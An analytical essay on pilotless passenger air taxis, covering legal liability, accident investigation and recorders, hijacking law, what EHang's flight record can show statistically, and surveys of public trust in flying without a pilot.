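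When no remote pilot can intervene, the operator could still be prosecuted. But the law is worded in terms of connivance, which fits badly because nobody can connive with software. In 2024 the Commission thought that an operator accused of breaking a rule directly should have a defence if it had used a certified system and maintained it properly. With that defence, a software error could kill passengers without anyone having committed a crime. That may be the right result if every company took reasonable care, and the families could still claim compensation.

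In 2026 the Law Commission recommended reforming these offences as a whole. It found them unnecessarily complicated, unclear about defences and capable of producing results that are hard to justify. One useful change would be to hold a remote pilot criminally liable for what the software did only if the prosecution can show that the pilot had a realistic chance to prevent it.

### Keeping the investigation apart from the prosecution

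Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, countries investigate air accidents to prevent future ones, and their investigators do not decide blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and should try to publish a final report within 12 months. Investigators can recommend changes at any point, and whoever receives a recommendation has 90 days to act on it, promise to act or explain a refusal.

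In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which is independent of the police and the aviation regulator, investigates the cause. The police may investigate separately at the same time, but the AAIB will not help them build a criminal case. Its reports also leave out people's names. A supervisor who misread an alert is more likely to admit it if investigators do not pass the conversation straight to a prosecutor, and the admission gives them a reason to redesign the screen.

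The separation is incomplete because, as the Law Commission points out, courts can use findings from a published AAIB report in civil and criminal cases. American law goes further in one respect by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages.

Fear of punishment also affects how much investigators learn from smaller incidents. In 2022 the Civil Aviation Authority received about 44 mandatory reports a month on unmanned aircraft. Comparisons with other kinds of flying suggested that it should have received between 67 and 468. People said they didn't report incidents partly because they feared penalties and partly because they were unsure whom to tell. If supervisors don't report near misses, investigators may not learn that a display is confusing until after a fatal crash.

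The countries that designed, built, registered and operated an aircraft may all send representatives to a crash investigation, and foreign investigators bring some independence. If an EHang aircraft crashed in Thailand, Thai investigators would lead and Chinese ones could take part. If it crashed in Hefei, China would fill all these roles. Hefei also part-owns the local operator, so the investigators' independence from both the company and the local authorities would matter even more.

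Some international reporting rules also exempt small aircraft. Countries must send ICAO a preliminary report only for aircraft over 2,250 kilograms and a final report only for those over 5,700. The EH216-S, at 620 kilograms, is well below both limits. Regulators in other countries could easily miss a lesson from one of its accidents, so the limits should not apply to pilotless aircraft that carry passengers.

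### Recorders in the air and on the ground

Investigators recovered Air France 447's recorders from the ocean floor two years after the crash. According to Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), the data showed how the pilots' interaction with the automation turned a fairly minor problem into a catastrophe. Without that data, people might still be arguing about whether the aircraft or its crew failed.

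British certification conditions already require recorders on piloted eVTOLs. The Law Commission recommends that remotely piloted eVTOLs also be able to detect and record information about accidents and near accidents. It would make flight data recorders mandatory for flights on which nobody can intervene, on drones as well as passenger aircraft.

These recommendations concern the aircraft, but some of the most important evidence will be on the ground. In the Nogales crash, a lever on a ground console cut off the fuel. A recorder on the aircraft might have shown the engine losing fuel, but not that the lever was in the wrong place. A ground station should therefore record its screens, alarms, commands and voice calls, the condition of the control link, and which other aircraft the supervisor is watching.

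To establish the cause of an accident, investigators need logs whose clocks agree. Suppose an air taxi can reach a safe field only if it receives an order by 12:00:15. The ground station's log shows an alert at 12:00:04 and an order at 12:00:13, so the supervisor seems to have acted in time and the aircraft to have failed to respond. But if the ground station's clock was five seconds slow, the alert appeared at 12:00:09 and the order went out at 12:00:18, three seconds too late. The supervisor took nine seconds either way, but investigators would now ask why the alert was late instead of looking for a fault in the aircraft.

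The aircraft needs a crash-resistant recorder because a battery fire could destroy ordinary memory and the control link may fail before impact. It could also send a copy of its data to the ground while the link works. The operator should not hold the only copy of the ground recordings, since they might show that the operator had assigned the supervisor too many aircraft. Automatically sending a locked copy to the accident investigators after a crash would protect the supervisor, and would also protect an honest operator from accusations of tampering.

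### Finding out why the software chose

An ordinary flight recorder shows what an aircraft did. To explain an automatic landing, investigators also need to know what information the software had and which other landing sites it rejected. For rule-based software, a useful log would list every site considered, its score and the data behind the score. If the software chose a field with a power line because its map was out of date, the log would show a high score for the field and no power line in the data. Investigators could then correct the map, run the program again and see whether it chose another field.

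Machine-learned software is harder to investigate because even experts may be unable to tell why it made a choice. The Law Commission thought in 2024 that an effective investigation would probably require both somewhat explainable software and access to the relevant data.

Recording the camera images and the exact version of the software would at least let investigators repeat the decision, then change one thing at a time. If the software rejects a field with a dark shadow across it but accepts the same field with the shadow removed, the shadow affected the choice. Investigators would have to test many such changes and could still miss features that mattered only in combination. Software that keeps learning in service makes this harder, because the version in use at the time of the crash may no longer exist unless the operator saved a copy.

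The software's own written explanation would be weaker evidence than these tests. It might give nearby people as the reason the aircraft avoided a field when the actual reason was the shadow.

Investigators can sometimes prevent another accident without a complete explanation of the first. Once they know that shadows cause the software to make bad choices, they can recommend grounding the fleet or restricting flights when the sun is low. Blaming a person or company requires further evidence, such as test records showing that engineers had seen the problem and released the software anyway.

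Manufacturers may resist handing over software they regard as a trade secret. The AAIB has the power to demand information in Britain, but for a foreign manufacturer such as EHang or Wisk, it has to work through investigators in the manufacturer's country, who may have weaker powers. A regulator could avoid the problem by making access to the software and its test records a condition of approving the aircraft.

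### When someone seizes control

Investigators must also consider whether the supervisor actually sent an order. An outsider with access to the system might send a command that looked like the supervisor's, so the logs need to record where each command came from and whether the system verified the sender. Without that record, a supervisor could be blamed for someone else's attack, or could falsely blame an attacker for their own carelessness.

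Under British law, a hijacker must be on board an aircraft in flight and take control of it by force or threats. Someone who used a computer in another city to seize an air taxi would not meet that definition, although other offences might apply. The Law Commission recommends extending hijacking to cover people who are not on board and control gained by technological means. The offence would also cover the period from preparation for the flight until 24 hours after landing.

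These changes would bring British law into line with the Beijing Protocol, a 2010 addition to the international treaty on hijacking. The UK has signed the protocol but not ratified it. The Commission also wants clearer offences for interfering with aircraft navigation signals and data, and for deliberately using an automated system to send false information that endangers a flight.

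## Is there good reason to trust these aircraft, and do people trust them?

Whether pilotless air taxis deserve trust depends largely on how often they crash. Public trust is a separate question, because passengers may refuse a safe aircraft or board a dangerous one. EHang's flight record is the main evidence on safety, and it is much weaker than the number of flights suggests. In surveys, most people say they would rather have a pilot on board.

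### What 90,000 safe flights can show

In June 2026 EHang announced that the EH216-S had completed more than 90,000 "safe flights" by May. The company did not define "safe", but suppose that none of those flights killed anyone.

If each flight has a chance p of a fatal accident, the chance of n flights in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is therefore

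3 ÷ 90,000 = 1 fatal accident in 30,000 flights

If the true rate of fatal accidents were one in 30,000 flights, EHang would still have had about a 5% chance of flying 90,000 times without one. The true rate could also be far lower.

An airline with that rate would be very dangerous. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives averages of six fatal accidents and 34.5 million flights a year between 2021 and 2025, or about one fatal accident in 5.8 million flights. The upper bound for EHang is about 190 times as high. EHang would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show with the same confidence that it matched the airlines.

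Helicopters are a fairer comparison because they also make short, low flights with few passengers. The US Helicopter Safety Team (USHST)'s *Monthly Safety Report* (2026) gives a rate of 0.37 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for 2021 to 2025 under the American rules for charter and other on-demand flights. The team wants to halve the earlier rate of 0.33 by 2029, but so far the rate has risen. For all American civil helicopters, including private ones, the average was 0.63 between 2020 and 2024, according to USHST's *Monthly Safety Report* (2024).

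These rates are per hour, and EHang reports flights. The comparison therefore depends on how long the flights lasted.

| Assumed average flight | Hours in 90,000 flights | Upper bound per 100,000 hours | Compared with US charter helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30,000 | 10 | 27 times |
| 5 minutes | 7,500 | 40 | 108 times |

Twenty minutes is about as long as an EH216-S can fly, so the first row is generous to EHang.

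A fleet as dangerous as American charter helicopters would average only 0.11 fatal accidents in 30,000 hours, and would have about a 90% chance of having none. Even a fleet ten times as dangerous would have a one-in-three chance of having none. EHang's record is consistent with a safe aircraft, but a fairly dangerous one could easily have produced it too.

To show that its aircraft are at least as safe as helicopters, EHang would need about 811,000 flight hours without a fatal accident, or 2.4 million flights of 20 minutes. The roughly 400 aircraft it has delivered could reach that total in about 20 months if each made ten such flights a day. Showing that they are at least as safe as airliners would take about 12 years at the same rate.

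Passengers may also want pilotless aircraft to be safer than piloted ones, not just as safe. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed people in China and estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before the public would tolerate them. If passengers wanted air taxis to be four times as safe as charter helicopters, EHang would need more than three million hours without a fatal accident.

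Minor accidents could provide evidence sooner because they are more common. American helicopters had 3.72 accidents of all kinds per 100,000 flight hours between 2020 and 2024, about six times their rate of fatal accidents. If "safe" meant that none of EHang's 90,000 flights had any accident at all, and each flight lasted 20 minutes, the upper bound on the aircraft's accident rate would be less than three times the helicopter rate. It would be useful to know what EHang means by "safe".

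### What kind of flights were they?

The calculation also depends on past flights resembling the ones passengers will take, and many probably do not. The count may include empty flights, short flights and tests in good weather. At the Yamanashi demonstration in November, the longer of the two flights had nobody on board.

Empty flights still test the motors, batteries and software, so they provide some evidence about whether the aircraft will stay in the air. They provide much less evidence about how it handles with two adults on board, or whether a passenger will unbuckle in turbulence. If only one flight in ten carried people, there would be 9,000 passenger flights on record, and the upper bound on the fatal accident rate would rise to one in 3,000 flights.

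eVTOL News' *EHang EH216-S (production model)* lists more than 1,000 flights with people on board by July 2018. More recent totals are harder to interpret. In its first-quarter results, EHang (2026) said that its two certified operators had completed more than 3,000 missions since March 2025 with no accidents or violations. Three months later, an EHang executive told 闫 that the company had made more than 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei alone.

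If both counts started in March 2025, Hefei must have had about 2,000 flights in three months, or 22 a day. In June the site planned only 14 a day. The larger count may have started earlier or include flights that the operators did not count as missions.

The worldwide total has a similar problem. EHang attributed its 90,000 flights to the EH216-S, and Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) attributes a later total of nearly 100,000 to the same model, although that figure covers the whole EH216 series, including the cargo and firefighting versions. Those versions share many parts with the EH216-S but do a different job.

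The Chinese flights also stayed within the strict limits of the aircraft's approval. A clean record under those limits would be weak evidence that the aircraft could fly safely over a busy city at night.

Changes to the aircraft also make earlier flights less informative. In June EHang announced a new cabin air-conditioning system and a vehicle that cools batteries between flights, so that each aircraft can fly more often. The company says the air conditioning does not compromise safety. But frequent flights in hot weather put different demands on a battery than occasional demonstrations do, and only flights under the new conditions can test how well it performs.

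### Accidents with nobody on board

Independent investigators have examined crashes of similar aircraft. The most relevant crash happened at Indiantown, Florida, on 23 October 2025, when the company AIR was testing a prototype two-seat eVTOL under an experimental certificate (Weitering, 2025, *Air One eVTOL Prototype Crashes in Florida*). Nobody was on board or hurt, but the impact and a fire destroyed the aircraft.

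The prototype had eight pairs of electric motors, a layout much like that of the EH216-S. A remote pilot flew it while watching it directly, and a colleague at a ground station monitored its data. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the NTSB's accident records, the first circuit of the airfield was normal. On the second, the motors began to heat up, so the remote pilot started to slow the aircraft and bring it down to land. A witness's video, which covers only the last eight seconds of the flight, shows the aircraft flying level, then suddenly pitching up until it was nearly vertical and falling sideways to the ground.

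The motors had a protective feature that shut them down if the electric current rose too sharply. During a manoeuvre, one of the rear motors probably shut down for this reason. The motors next to it then had to work harder, so their current spiked and they shut down too. The front motors kept pushing upwards, so the nose rose and the aircraft fell out of control.

Each motor failure made the next more likely, so an engineer who treated the failures as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of this crash. The protection worked as intended for each motor but caused the crash that destroyed the aircraft. This explanation relies partly on the manufacturer's own tests of similar motor controllers, though the NTSB accepted it as the probable cause.

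The EH216-S may not share this weakness. It has a type certificate, while AIR's aircraft was experimental, and EHang may set its motor protection differently. Passengers still have good reason to ask whether EHang has tested what happens to the neighbouring motors when one stops during a hard manoeuvre.

Companies have lost other prototypes in tests without people on board. *Experimental Air Taxi Crashes in California*, a note by the American law firm Snell & Wilmer, describes the crash of a Joby prototype in February 2022. Tracking data suggested the aircraft had reached more than 270 miles (435 kilometres) an hour. In August 2023 a prototype from the British company Vertical Aerospace crashed during a remotely piloted test after a propeller blade came off.

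Joby and Vertical are developing air taxis that will have a pilot on board, but they ran these tests without one on board because the tests were dangerous. Engineers often push a prototype towards its limits to learn where it fails. These crashes therefore show what can go wrong, but we cannot use them to estimate an accident rate for passenger flights.

### Who could check the record?

Outsiders currently have to take EHang's totals largely on trust. A regulator could help by publishing, for each operator, the number of flights, the hours flown, the number of people on board, and every diversion, lost link and emergency landing. Those numbers would be useful long before there were enough flights to measure the rate of fatal accidents.

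The evidence on driverless cars is better. American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety regulator. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads, and found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in that result, but other researchers can check the crash reports and argue about whether the comparison is fair.

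Air accident investigators would also need to learn how these aircraft fail. The United Arab Emirates raised this in *Investigation of Advanced Air Mobility Accidents and Incidents*, a paper for ICAO's assembly, which says eVTOLs will need an international framework for safety, including accident investigation. Such a framework could require countries to share reports on accidents with no one on board. Without that requirement, a foreign regulator could easily have overlooked the Florida crash, although it may be the most useful warning so far for aircraft with many small motors.

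### What people say about flying without a pilot

Recent research often treats the air taxi as one transport option among several. *Exclusive and Shared Electric Flying Taxis* (2026) reviews *stated-preference* surveys, in which people choose between imaginary trips with different prices and travel times. In a 2025 Jakarta survey, travel time and cost were among the strongest influences on whether people would use a flying taxi, but trust and safety also mattered. In a 2024 survey of American commuters, men and people who often used ride-hailing were more likely to choose an air taxi. A 2019 Munich survey found that time, cost and perceived safety influenced people's choices about driverless taxis and autonomous flying taxis.

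A survey has to offer the same trip with and without a pilot to show how much the pilot matters. *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which had people take a simulated air taxi flight, reviews several earlier studies that made this comparison. In those studies, people choosing among aircraft with different cockpit crews were least willing to fly in one with no human pilot. They preferred a human pilot even when the automated flight was cheaper.

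A pilot on the ground seems to reassure people much less than a pilot on board. In one study, participants who read about a remotely operated air taxi had, on average, similar intentions to use it as those who read about an autonomous one. This does not prove that a remote pilot makes no difference, and reading about a remote pilot is different from hearing one speak in the cabin. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects a remote pilot to win over nervous passengers.

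What the person on board can do may also matter. In a virtual-reality experiment, a supervising pilot in the cabin influenced how people responded to an autonomous passenger drone. Another study offered participants a flight attendant and did not find the same effect. Perhaps passengers want someone who can take over, not just company, but the studies also differed in other ways.

Being alone may make people more nervous. In a survey for NASA published in 2018, about 1,700 people in five American cities generally preferred to have a pilot on board. Some were apprehensive about flying alone in an automated or remotely piloted aircraft, as EHang's first sightseeing passengers were due to do.

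Older opinion polls give very different impressions, partly because they asked different questions. Some of the organisations behind them also had an interest in the results. Airbus makes aircraft, and members of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, could lose their jobs to automation. The bank UBS was advising investors on how much airlines could save by removing pilots. EASA, as the regulator, had less to gain from a particular result.

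| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, 2021 | 3,690 residents of six European urban areas | Attitude to urban air mobility, including drones | 83% positive |
| Airbus, 2019 | 1,540 people in Los Angeles, Mexico City, New Zealand and Switzerland | Views on urban air mobility | 44.5% in support; 41.4% thought it safe |
| ALPA, 2018 | American adults | Comfort in an airliner without a pilot | About four in five uncomfortable |
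| UBS, 2017 | About 8,000 people in five countries | Willingness to take a pilotless flight | 17% likely; 54% unlikely |

The same person could answer EASA favourably and UBS unfavourably, because a European might like the idea of drones carrying medicine across a city and still refuse to board an airliner without a pilot. The union's result is broadly similar to that of UBS, although the two had different interests, so the union's sponsorship is not a good enough reason to dismiss it.

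About half the people UBS asked said they would not buy a ticket for a pilotless flight even if it cost less. But UBS and ALPA asked about airliners, and a flight of several hours is quite different from five minutes above a park. Sightseers are also paying for the experience of flying without a pilot, which might put off commuters. These polls probably underestimate how many people would try a short ride once, and they are weak evidence of how many would use an air taxi every week.

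### People who have already flown

EHang's passengers seem to like the flights. The company reported an average satisfaction score of 4.94 out of 5, according to 吴. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, has published a video of passengers from around the world giving feedback.

A score this high is hard to interpret because most of the passengers were reportedly invited guests, and people who were afraid could decline. Suppose EHang invited 1,000 people, 300 accepted, and nearly all of them gave the flight full marks. The average would be close to 5, although 70% of those invited did not want to fly.

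The passengers were also rating flights on which nothing went wrong. They could judge the view, the noise and how smoothly the aircraft landed, but someone who had enjoyed ten trips would know little more than someone who had taken none about a fault that might appear once in 100,000 flights.

Experience may still make people less afraid. Researchers could test this by asking people before and after a flight how willing they are to fly, and by following up with those who declined. In a simulator, they could safely include a diversion or a failed motor. EHang has avoided the need for willing passengers at some demonstrations. Its first public flight in Hong Kong carried a robot in the passenger seat, according to the Latvian news site Mixnews, citing the *South China Morning Post*.

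### What happens to trust after a crash?

An accident can delay pilotless air taxis even if it involves a different type of aircraft. A crash in Beijing on 26 June 2026 held up EHang's approval in Hefei. Hu's *EHang makes eVTOLs* reports that a two-seat light aircraft flew into the Citic Tower, killing its pilot and injuring 13 people on the ground. Some companies stopped sightseeing flights while they waited for official guidance.

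Regulators became more cautious about low flights in general after the crash, though a supporter of automation might have used it as an argument for replacing pilots. Their caution was reasonable because the crash also raised questions about how they control the airspace over a city. Investors lost confidence too, and Bank of America's analysts cut their rating of EHang's shares by two grades. None of this shows whether passengers became more reluctant to fly.

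People may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Only small sums of money were at stake, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for someone boarding an aircraft. But the result suggests that air taxis could lose passengers after one crash even if they had a better safety record than helicopters.

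Trust also depends on what the company says after a crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

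Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played a video that included the dragging, but did not mention it. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop.

Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

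Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been completely open with regulators, because dragging an injured person was a serious failure. But by leaving out the dragging, the company gave them a reason to doubt everything else it told them. That is another reason to automatically send investigators a copy of an air taxi's recordings.

The damage to public trust seems to have been smaller than the damage to Cruise. In annual surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose sharply from 55% in early 2022 to 68% in early 2023, before the Cruise crash. It was 66% in early 2024, a few months after the crash, and 61% a year later. By April 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, mostly in cities where people could see its cars every day.

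National averages could hide a loss of trust in San Francisco, and people who feared driverless taxis could take another car. Still, the figures suggest that one company's disgrace need not ruin its competitors. An air taxi company may find it harder to regain trust, because an air taxi crash is more likely than a car crash to kill everyone on board, and there are few other pilotless flights to help rebuild confidence.

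### Does a person on the ground reassure passengers more than they can help?

A remote supervisor can help a passenger who collapses but can do little about a sudden motor failure. In Florida, the remote pilot was watching the aircraft directly and had already begun to bring it down, but could not save it.

If a company tells passengers that a trained person is watching the flight and can step in, many will probably assume that person could fly the aircraft to safety. Wisk's supervisor cannot fly the aircraft, and may be watching two others at the same time.

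Another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) suggests that even a little human control can be reassuring. People were much more willing to rely on an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. But the participants made those adjustments themselves, whereas an air taxi passenger has to rely on a stranger on the ground. That may be why people responded similarly to remotely operated and autonomous air taxis, and it suggests that a remote supervisor may not reassure passengers much.

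False reassurance could also do harm in an emergency, because a passenger who expects the supervisor to fix everything might wait for instructions instead of using the fire extinguisher. A passenger with too little faith in the software might panic during a normal diversion. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, rather than as much trust as possible.

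Companies could test how much of the reassurance rests on a misunderstanding by giving two groups of people different descriptions of the supervisor's role. One group would be told that "a remote pilot oversees your flight". The other would be told that the supervisor can talk to passengers and divert the aircraft to another landing site but cannot fly it, and may be watching two other aircraft. If the second group were much less willing to fly, companies using the first description would be selling tickets by misleading people. Whatever the result, operators should use the second description, because passengers need to know before take-off what the person on the ground can do for them.
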